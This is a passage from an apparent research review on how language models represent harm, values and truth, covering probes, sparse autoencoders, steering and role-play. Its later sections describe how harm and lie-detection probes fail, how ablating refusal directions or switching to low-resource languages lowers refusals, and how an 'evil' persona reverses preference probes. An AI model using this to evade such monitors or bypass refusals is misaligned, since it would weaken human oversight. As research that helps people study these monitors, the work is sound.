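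The wording of the texts doesn't seem to explain the circle in Abootorabi and colleagues' results. When they had a language model reword every question and answer, the correlation for differences in means in Qwen stayed at 0.46, and the correlation for sparse features fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. The same model had written most of the answers that don't express a value, so this test rules out an effect of phrasing but not an effect of the content of those answers.

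Labels are a more serious concern. The main source contained 9,324 arguments but supplied about 25,500 examples, so the average argument appears under at least 2.7 different values. Suppose two values have a share f of their examples in common, and the examples are otherwise unrelated. If each direction is the average of n perpendicular vectors of length 1, fn of them shared, the dot product of the two directions is fn/n² = f/n and the squared length of each is 1/n. Their cosine is therefore

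(f/n) / (1/n) = f

Two values that share 30% of their examples would have a cosine of 0.3, even if the model represented no connection between them. If crowdworkers tended to attach neighbouring values to the same argument, part of the circular arrangement would come from the labels. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a new set with as many single-label arguments as they could find, about half the total. The correlation for sparse features in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for the model's unprocessed activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so part of the drop may reflect the change of examples.

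Some evidence suggests that labels alone wouldn't produce a circle. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a classifier to detect 19 Schwartz values in sentences. Building the order of the circle into its training helped no more than building in a random order. Using the circle to adjust the classifier's choice of labels afterwards made its sets of labels more consistent with the theory, but using a map of which labels occur together in the data did not. In their data, at least, the pattern of which labels occur together doesn't simply reproduce Schwartz's circle.

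Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group the moral sentences by their activations in Olmo 2 7B, without giving it the moral foundation labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the foundations and 0 is chance, the groups scored 0.03 at best. So although the model contains the information needed to tell the foundations apart, its representations of moral sentences differ mainly in other ways. A probe finds the division it is trained to find, so labels based on another theory might have produced equally accurate directions. Researchers could test this by labelling the same sentences for what Schein and Gray consider important, such as how vulnerable the victim is and whether the agent meant to do damage.

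### How far models and people agree

A model can depart from a moral theory and still resemble how people make moral judgments. Yu and colleagues cite 2023 cross-cultural research by Mohammad Atari and others, which found that the division between individual and group concerns didn't hold in every society. The division was also absent from people's ratings of the war film clips, in which harm, cheating, betrayal and degradation rose and fell together.

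Studies of models disagree about this division. Abootorabi and colleagues also computed directions for moral foundations and found that those in the same group were more alike than those in different groups, by 0.04 to 0.10 in cosine similarity for the activation-based methods. But they used a revised theory that splits fairness into equality, which it groups with care, and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve, which it groups with loyalty and authority. Yu and colleagues had found fairness close to loyalty and authority, so moving half of it into that group could make the theory fit better even if the models didn't differ.

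The comparison with Schwartz's circle lacks a human benchmark. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that even people's questionnaire answers match the idealised circle only approximately. If those answers correlated with the circle at 0.6, a model at 0.51 would be close to human, but if they correlated at 0.9, it would be far off. Researchers could compare models with people more directly, without relying on the theory, by asking people to judge how similar the values expressed in pairs of the same texts are and correlating those judgements with the model's cosine similarities. The agreement between one group of people and another would show how high a model could reasonably score.

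## Features with several meanings and concepts spread over many features

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may also respond to other things, even if every request was labeled correctly. One reason is that an activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a large model probably represents far more concepts than that.

### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features (properties of the input) into two numbers and then recover them. When most features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Representing more features than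 the network has dimensions is called superposition, and it means the features' directions can't all be perpendicular.

Suppose the five features are harm, medicine, cookery, sport and military history, in that order around the pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while features two corners apart have a cosine of −0.81. If several features are active, the activation is the sum of their directions. The harm reading is the dot product of this sum with the harm direction.

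| Active features | Harm reading |
|---|---|
| Harm | 1.00 |
| Medicine | 0.31 |
| Medicine, at double strength | 0.62 |
| Medicine and military history | 0.62 |
| Harm and cookery | 0.19 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag a question about battlefield surgery and miss a request for help with poisoning a stew. Elhage and colleagues call such errors interference. A network can filter out weak interference. For example, subtracting 0.4 from each reading and setting negative results to zero removes the 0.31 that medicine alone produces. But the battlefield question has exactly the same activation as a request with harm active at a strength of 0.62, so nothing that reads only this activation could tell them apart. Interference also affects steering, because adding three units of the harm direction raises the medicine reading by 0.93, almost as much as a real medical question would.

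Interference is much weaker in a real model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active at equal strength, their effects on the harm reading partly cancel, typically leaving a total of √100 × 0.016 = 0.16.

According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), toy models avoid overlap between features that often occur together and tolerate it between features that rarely do. Medicine and harm occur together in questions about overdoses, for instance, so a language model that follows this pattern should keep them fairly separate. If a harm probe flags innocent medical questions, the cause is more likely to be that many of its harmful training examples mentioned drugs than that the two features overlap. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports similar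 mistakes. Its probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful, and it concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm.

### How sparse autoencoders try to separate features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by giving each feature a number of its own. It turns an activation x into a much longer list f, most of which is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

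f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one learned feature. Training reduces

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features. Typically, x has 4,096 numbers and f has 16,384, of which about 100 are active for any one input.

The second term is included because an activation can be written as a sum of overlapping directions in many ways, and the sparsest is usually the best guess. In the pentagon, though, this guess is wrong for the battlefield question. The penalty is 2 when the question is written as medicine plus military history and only 0.62 when it is written as harm, so a sparse autoencoder would represent it as harm. Such coincidences should be rare in thousands of dimensions, but the preference for few features causes other problems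 there.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary (the set of learned features) tends to split broad features into narrower ones. A feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B had two features for words beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. Splitting is a minor problem if researchers can find all the narrower features. The separate Llama features for physical and emotional suffering, both part of care, may be an example of splitting, as may the refusal features that are specific to one category.

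Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents harm along a direction h, and requests about weapons add a perpendicular direction w, so that a request for a weapon has activation h + w. An autoencoder could represent this with two features, each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. Or it could learn one feature pointing along h + w. Since feature directions have length 1 and h + w has length √2, that feature's strength and penalty are both about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well, so training favours the single feature. The "harm" feature then does not activate on weapons requests but looks sensible on everything else.

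Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy model with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. But when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, as weapons requests would with harm, the autoencoder's version of the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was active.

They then looked for absorption in real models, using the first letters of words because the right answers are known. One Gemma feature responds to words that start with S, but not to "short", which activates a separate feature for that word. This second feature has only about a fifth of the main feature's cosine with the "starts with S" direction, but it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing it greatly impaired the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing everything in it except its "starts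 with S" component made little difference. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and more of it in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. No single feature identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe.

The concept "starts with S" is clearly coherent, since everyone agrees which words it covers, but sparse autoencoders still don't have one reliable feature for it. The lack of a single "harm" feature is therefore weak evidence that harm is incoherent.

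No one has tested whether absorption affects the concept of harm, and it can do so only if the model has a general harm direction. Chanin and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to test this. A researcher would take weapons requests that don't activate the "harm" feature, remove the harm probe's direction from the weapons feature, and check whether the model still classifies the requests as potentially harmful.

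### Sparse features against plain probes

If sparse autoencoders found a model's real concepts, a detector using a few of them should not depend on accidental patterns in its training data and should work well on unfamiliar prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with harmful intent. They trained detectors on Gemma 2 9B using HarmBench and Alpaca. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless tasks involved harmful text, such as counting its words. They then tested the detectors on different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

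An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the final test. No single sparse feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could fit it, but they did worse than the probe on the final test. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The probe's success is surprising because Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes failed on unfamiliar datasets. The harder training examples probably helped, and success was measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Smith and colleagues had also removed misleading differences in format, which sparse features helped them find. For example, only Alpaca contained questions, so a feature that detects question marks was one of the best for telling the two datasets apart.

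The sparse features leave out some information about harm. A probe trained on activations rebuilt from those features, rather than on the original activations, lost only 0.002 of AUC on familiar data but 0.048 on the final test.

Results on other tasks are similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 tasks, and Fomin reports that sparse features did worse in 98% of settings. Smith and colleagues mention one exception, a study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues in which sparse features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

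Fomin (2026) trained probes for malicious prompts on both sparse features and ordinary activations, again testing each probe on datasets it wasn't trained on. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse-feature detector trained without unsafe examples. It learns which features are normally active in safe prompts of each type and flags prompts that depart from that pattern.

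| Study | Model | Sparse features | Plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, AUC | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.838 | 0.912 |
| Fomin, accuracy | Gemma 3 27B | 76.2% | 68.3% |
| Chen, Kur and colleagues, AUC | Six models | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Fomin's Gemma result shows that plain probes don't always outperform sparse features. Even in Llama, much of the gap comes from one dataset of instructions hidden in other text, where sparse features were right 26% of the time and the plain probe 63%. The two were close on ordinary harmful requests, with sparse features at 93% and the plain probe at 91% on AdvBench, and 36% and 43% respectively on HarmBench.

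A probe trained on sparse features can still learn the wrong thing. Fomin found that 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama, and 44% in Gemma, lost at least half their weight when one dataset was left out of training. These features had been useful mainly because of that dataset.

The comparison in the last row is deliberately uneven, because only the plain probe was trained on unsafe examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues' detector would be useful against attacks that nobody has labelled yet. But it measures how unusual a prompt is, which is only a stand-in for harm. A standard measure of unusualness that doesn't select features this way also did nearly as well in most of the models.

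### Why a plain probe can succeed where features fail

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for their result and suspect that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned those concepts badly or missed some. The autoencoder may also have features for accidental patterns that are just as clear as its features for harm. They add that the plain probe's success would be surprising if harmful intent were only a vague idea that depends on who writes the labels.

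A little algebra makes it less so. If an activation is a sum of features, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, then a probe with weights w gives

w · x = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

A plain probe is a weighted sum of every feature in the model. If harmful intent were spread over 500 features, the probe's single direction could still combine all 500, while a detector limited to 20 features would miss most of them. So even a probe AUC of 0.999 doesn't show that the model has one feature for harmful intent.

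Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test sparse autoencoders, because even with a perfect one, a detector built from a few sensible concepts might not generalise to unfamiliar data better than a plain probe. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that a large gap in performance still implies a failure to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

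A commenter in the same discussion offered a third possibility, that the model may have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's. By the formula used earlier for Schwartz's circle, the two concepts would rank about 6% of prompt pairs differently. A plain probe can correct for this difference because it is trained on the benchmark's labels. An autoencoder that found "schmarmful intent" would look slightly wrong even though it had described the model correctly.

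The features involved also change when irrelevant context or formatting is added to a prompt. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) compared such additions with small edits to wording and punctuation, using 1,000 prompts. The additions changed the active features more than the edits did in all 27 autoencoders. They also trained a safety classifier on the sparse features of each of two models. For a given prompt, the features that shifted most consistently, up to 20 of them, accounted for 43% of the change in one classifier's score and 56% in the other's, so about half the effect was spread over other features. A list of harm features compiled from prompts without such additions would probably be incomplete.

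### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts can't be represented along a single direction, however good the tool for finding them is. The best-known example is the circle of days of the week that Joshua Engels and colleagues described in 2024. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day is about 51 degrees further round, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 along Monday's direction, so distinguishing them requires a second dimension. But one direction is enough to pick out the weekend. Saturday and Sunday both score 0.90 along the direction halfway between them, and no other day scores above 0.22. Harmfulness might similarly have a representation with several dimensions, of which a single direction is enough to answer the one question developers usually ask.

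In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent truth along more than one direction, using the cone method that Wollschläger and colleagues had developed for refusal. They gave five Qwen and Gemma models simple statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and asked for "Yes" or "No". Removing a single direction made the models wrong on nearly every statement they had answered correctly. Removing a direction chosen at random from a five-dimensional cone did the same for 97 to 100% of statements in the three larger models, but only 65% and 27% in the two smaller ones.

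The researchers conclude that the difference in means captures just one facet of truth, because only one axis of each cone overlapped with it. In Gemma 2 9B, the other axes all had cosines with it below 0.00000001. Random directions in a space that size would usually have a cosine of about 0.02, so the search procedure must have made those axes perpendicular to the difference in means. As with refusal, many perpendicular directions can also feed into one decision. The correct answer for a true statement was also always "Yes", so the cone may control agreement instead of truth. Asking whether each statement is false would distinguish the two.

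The same team found no valid direction for toxicity using ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Removing the difference in means stopped the model from refusing outright, but it still didn't write toxic text. Removing a direction from a second method made its output unintelligible. They couldn't train a cone without a working direction. They also found no cone for sentiment, although earlier researchers had found a single direction for it.

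The tests for truth and toxicity weren't equivalent, so the results don't show that truth is a coherent concept and toxicity isn't. For truth, the model had to judge a statement, while for toxicity it had to produce something it had learned to refuse. A direction that represents toxicity perfectly could fail that test, since removing it should make a model worse at recognising toxic text, not more likely to write it. Asking the model whether a statement is toxic would have been a fairer comparison.

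### One word, several senses

Words often have several meanings. "Paper" can mean a material, an essay or a newspaper, but it is still a coherent word because its senses are related and context usually makes clear which one is meant. "Harm" also has several senses, covering a broken arm, a ruined reputation and a polluted river. In McGrath and Haslam's questionnaire, people's judgements of bullying, trauma and prejudice were only loosely correlated. A model that learned the word "harm" from human text ought to represent it with several features, and finding them would be a sign that the model had learned the word well.

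If harm has one feature in a small dictionary and thirty in a large one, the large number points to a limit of the autoencoder. The same conclusion follows if a plain direction still transfers to kinds of harm it wasn't trained on, since the features would then have something in common that the autoencoder failed to isolate. Some newer designs reduce the problem. Smith and colleagues mention Matryoshka autoencoders, a modest change to the training objective that seems to have substantially reduced absorption.

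The case for several distinct concepts is stronger when different methods divide harm into the same kinds, when a probe for one kind fails on another despite matched wording, and when changing one kind of behaviour doesn't affect the others. In the pruning experiments, however, removing the weights for malware also reduced hate speech. Even if there are several concepts, "harm" would be incoherent only if they were unrelated, like the two meanings of "bank", or if people couldn't agree which of them a label referred to.

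Detecting harmfulness doesn't require deciding whether it is one concept or several. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a detector with up to 16 probes at one layer. Training assigns each harmful token to one probe that must flag it, and requires every probe to leave harmless tokens unflagged. Two such probes could handle the earlier example of unrelated harms on opposite sides of harmless requests. However, adding probes creates more chances to flag harmless tokens by mistake. If each of 16 probes wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tokens, independently of the others, the detector would wrongly flag about 15%.

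## How a conversation changes what a direction means

A developer fits a harmfulness direction on one set of prompts and applies it to whatever users write later, including the fiftieth message of a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a direction still separates the same things as a conversation goes on. As the first section described, their "ethics" direction in Gemma 3 27B reversed after a short exchange about opposite day. Most of their experiments concern a direction for factuality, where people disagree less about the right answers.

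### The margin score

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and reword each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This balance stops a probe from succeeding just by detecting the word "No". They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the general questions, with no conversation beforehand, then kept its direction fixed while they varied the conversation before the questions.

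Their margin score measures how well the direction separates true answers from false ones:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the true and false answers to question qᵢ, and φ is the probe's score w · x + b. The following example uses made-up scores for the answers to two questions about chakras, the energy centres that some spiritual traditions locate in the body.

| Question | When asked | True answer | False answer | Difference |
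|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can chakras cure infections? | Before a conversation | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Can people be healthy without opening their chakras? | Before | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| Can chakras cure infections? | After | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Can people be healthy without opening their chakras? | After | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

The margin falls from 7 to −4. A conversation that lowered every score by 3 wouldn't change the margin, because the 3 cancels in each subtraction. The constant b cancels too, leaving w · (x⁺ − x⁻) for each question. Moving the probe's threshold therefore can't fix a negative margin, which means that the true and false answers have swapped places along the direction.

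### Opposite day

When the user announced that it was opposite day, the separation between true and false answers shrank. After two examples of reversed answers, such as saying "Yes" when asked whether the Earth is larger than the Sun, it was negative even for science questions that the probe hadn't seen in training. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 11.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must still have used the correct answers to produce the wrong ones. The directions for factuality and ethics also reversed in Qwen 3 14B, though less cleanly.

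Both directions may therefore have tracked only the answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues corrected the factuality direction for this with opposite-day training examples and used the corrected version in their later experiments. They didn't report a similar correction for ethics.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The corrected direction still reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published discussion of whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither, but the researchers replayed both as if it had. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma's own answers before and after.

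| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The margin similarly stayed about the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The original direction, trained without opposite day, behaved much like the corrected one. The reversal also appeared at nearly every layer where the probe could identify general facts. Chakras are a clearer case than subjective experiences, because people disagree about what a model should say when asked whether it has them.

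The reversal also happened when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so it doesn't depend on replaying another model's words. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims, and the margin partly recovered but stayed negative.

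Fiction had much less effect than the conversations did. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its representations of the relevant facts hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them somewhat more. The reversals were weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter Gemma and largely absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

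These experiments cover only a few conversations and measure the activation after the answer is in place. A reversed margin therefore doesn't show that the direction caused Gemma to answer differently.

### Steering can reverse too

To test whether such a direction affects the model's answers, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another one at the token just before the answer, where the same information may lie along a different direction. With no conversation beforehand, steering along this new direction made Gemma answer "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it answer "No" more often. After the consciousness conversation, steering had a similar effect to steering with no conversation.

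In the simple model of refusal used earlier, the effect of steering doesn't depend on the activation, so it can't reverse. A reversal means that the later layers respond differently after the conversation. So a conversation can change both which answers score highly on a direction and how the model uses that direction. A developer who tested a steering vector only on single prompts could miss both changes.

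### Did the direction ever mean factuality?

The probe may have learned something that usually accompanies truth, such as how likely an answer is or whether it follows instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found this problem in eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then put the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt.

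Some probes did worse than chance on this test. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC of a probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied fell from 0.90 to 0.33. In another test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Seven of the eight probes ranked the wrong answers higher, so they seem to have tracked compliance with the instruction more than truth.

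Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples where the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly. Its AUC under the character prompts was 0.98 in Llama and at least 0.90 in all three models. So, at least in single exchanges, Gemma 3 27B has a direction that separates truth from falsehood even when the model plays a character who believes the falsehood.

This makes the chakras result more puzzling, because Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their direction on reversed answers. Unlike theirs, the successful probe reads the end of a full sentence instead of a single "Yes" or "No", and its training data includes negated statements. But von Klinski and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges. Running it on the chakras conversation would show whether better training is enough or whether long conversations have a separate effect.

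### Playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals reflect role-play. The debate is their best evidence, since a lasting change of view wouldn't reverse with every speaker. Role-play could also explain why stories had less effect, because the model can write about a character without speaking as one. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar difference in behaviour. When the same eight harmful answers appeared in a prompt as examples of how to respond, their effect on a test of broad misalignment was 30 to 32 percentage points greater than when they appeared as someone else's documents.

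Some topics seem to draw models out of their usual role even when nobody asks them to play another. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction from the difference between a model's ordinary activations and its activations while playing hundreds of characters. In three models, activations stayed near the ordinary assistant's during coding and writing tasks but moved away during conversations about emotional problems or the model's own awareness. The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position along this direction well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but it was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This fits the quick swings in the debate. The results also suggest that a probe is especially likely to fail in the consciousness conversation.

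But distance from the assistant role doesn't measure harmfulness. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

### Has the model changed what it represents as true?

A conversation might also change how the model represents the facts. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as a change in a model's stated beliefs or behavior. By that definition, the chakras conversation changed Gemma's beliefs, but reciting a script would also change an actor's beliefs. A separate measure of what the model represents as true would help to distinguish a change in belief from playing a role.

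In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes and challenges to test whether models believe what they say in character. They had models play historical people such as Darwin, and scored false statements that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B adopt its character every time, but its representation of truth changed little. Even fine-tuning the model on answers given in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged on these claims, the fine-tuned model defended them 14% of the time.

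Training that caused emergent misalignment had a larger effect. It raised falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. Training can therefore change what a model represents as true much more than playing a part usually does.

These results make it less likely that a role alone reversed Gemma's factuality direction. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character, whereas the chakras conversation contained many of the false claims. Gemma's direction might partly track whether an answer agrees with what the speaker has already said. That would explain the swings in the debate and the stability of general facts. Researchers could test this by describing the chakras character without stating any of its claims, then asking the same questions.

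The distinction between true and false generally remains when context is added. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context usually moved true and false statements further apart, although it also changed the direction between them. Relevant context usually had more effect than random context.

### Values under an evil persona

The follow-up experiments on factuality do not show what would happen to a better-trained direction for harmfulness or values. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which also uses Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model to choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict which it preferred. They then scored 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless task on the same topic.

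In its ordinary role, the model scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average. When prompted to be evil, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe trained on a separate model's representation of the same text didn't show this reversal, so the wording of the prompt probably doesn't fully explain it.

The direction seems to represent what the model's current character prefers. That meaning is fairly stable, but the direction's relationship to harm reverses with the character, so a researcher who tested only the ordinary assistant could easily have mistaken it for a direction for harmlessness. The effect of steering also depended on the character. Pushing towards preferred tasks made the evil character more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the ordinary assistant was.

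The meaning is only partly shared between characters. Scores from the ordinary assistant's probe correlated at only 0.24 with the evil character's preferences, although the two characters' preferences correlated at −0.15. Gilg and colleagues also found almost no transfer between the ordinary assistant and a version of Qwen 3.5 122B fine-tuned to be sadistic.

Longer conversations can strengthen a harmfulness signal. Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful and harmless conversations were generally easiest to separate when the model saw the whole history, so some of the signal came from earlier messages.

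### The same request in another language

Changing the language tends to weaken a direction without reversing it. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, and removing the English one greatly reduced refusals in the others. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also transferred to other languages. This is some of the strongest evidence that a direction can stay stable when the words of a prompt change completely, though it concerns refusal, not harmfulness.

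*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment in Qwen 2.5 14B with languages that have less training data. The last column below shows how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
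| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The Belarusian direction worked well in English, but the Bashkir direction had almost no effect there. Ivanova suggests that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses are too weak or noisy to control refusal. But a model doesn't always refuse less in languages with poorer separation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found better separation in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

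Value directions can transfer between languages too, but a shared direction doesn't guarantee the same judgement in every language. For *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values, including harmony and patriotism, and translated them into five languages. Directions computed from the Chinese versions also steered models in the other five. But before steering, the models' preferences varied by language. Mistral 7B's average support for the values was 63.6 in Chinese and 88.1 in English. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the moral judgements of 13 models changed with the language, while the moral ideas they applied stayed much the same.

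### How people's judgements change with context

People's judgements also depend on context. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) cites research on a "foreign-language effect" in people's moral judgements. Barsalou found that students rate different birds as typical when they take another country's point of view. Scott objects that these students may only be answering a different question, and the same objection could apply to a model playing a spiritual guide.

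The comparison fails when a whole category reverses. People mostly change their minds about borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, and hardly anyone starts to call chairs "not furniture" and cucumbers "furniture". Gemma's original factuality direction reversed on opposite day even for elementary science, whereas a person playing opposite day would still know that the Earth is smaller than the Sun.

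That comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because it compares people's sincere judgements with a probe's readings during a game. If a decoder trained on brain scans of people answering sincerely had learned to detect the answer they were about to give, its readings might also reverse on opposite day. A closer human comparison would have people argue for the claims in the chakras conversation, then ask them the same questions both in character and as themselves.

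## Whether steering values along one direction is a well-posed problem

A steering vector whose effect reverses during a conversation may or may not have failed, depending on what the developer wanted it to do. Under conditions that the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out in 1902, a problem is well-posed if it has a solution, it has only one, and the solution changes little when the data change little. In steering, the data are the labelled examples and the change the developer wants in the model's behaviour, and the solution is the vector that produces this change.

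### The conditions in two dimensions

Suppose the toy model from the first section refuses a request when its score, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, is above 3.9, and a developer wants a vector v that raises the score by 1.

refusal: 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ = 1

Many vectors do this, including (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 2), so the solution isn't unique. Suppose the developer also wants to keep the model's tone unchanged, and tone depends on 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂.

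tone: 0.8v₁ − 0.6v₂ = 0

Only (0.6, 0.8) meets both requirements. If reply length depends on x₁ and must also stay the same, v₁ has to be 0, and no vector meets all three requirements.

Even a unique solution can be unstable. Suppose the developer cares about the detail of medical answers instead of tone and length, and detail depends on 0.6x₁ + 0.7x₂. The direction for detail is then almost the same as the one for refusal, so the only vector that raises refusal by the required amount without changing detail is about (−11.7, 10). If new data changes the estimate of 0.7 to 0.75, the solution becomes (−25, 20), which is about twice as long.

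A real model has thousands of dimensions, so a single vector could satisfy many more requirements. But the model's later layers can respond differently to the same vector on different prompts, so each new prompt may add requirements.

### Setting a target

Someone has to choose the target before anyone can look for a vector that meets it. Psychiatrists A and C in Jafari and colleagues' study would have meant different things by "Make the chatbot clearer about its limits", so a vector that satisfied A might not satisfy C.

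Values can also conflict. Suppose a model represented Schwartz's 20 values at equal intervals around a circle in one plane, and a developer wanted to strengthen one value without changing one of its neighbours, 18 degrees away. The steering vector would have to be perpendicular to that neighbour, which puts it 72 degrees from the target value. Each unit of steering would then raise the target by cos 72° = 0.31 and the neighbour on the other side by cos 54° = 0.59, almost twice as much.

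Models match the circle only loosely and have many more dimensions, so this is an extreme case. But extra dimensions can't resolve a conflict between values that require incompatible replies. A reply can't both tell a relative about a patient's illness and keep it confidential. A developer who wants more honesty and more respect for privacy has to decide which matters more in such cases.

### Removing harmfulness altogether

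One possible way to avoid such choices is to erase harmfulness from the model's activations. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that this can be done faithfully in linear settings but not in general. They call an intervention faithful if the edited activations no longer encode harmful concepts and the model keeps its harmless abilities. They make the same argument in the version presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, titled *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*.

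The linear result comes from 2023 work by Nora Belrose and colleagues. They consider edits of the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If z is the label, the edit succeeds when

P Cov(x, z) = 0

After such an edit, no linear probe can predict the label better with the activations than without them. With two labels, this means that the harmful and harmless activations have the same average, which ablating the difference in means achieves.

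This condition is weaker than removing all information about harm. In an earlier example, two kinds of harmful request sat at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), with harmless requests at (0, 0). The harmful and harmless averages are already equal, so the condition requires no edit, even though distance from zero still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

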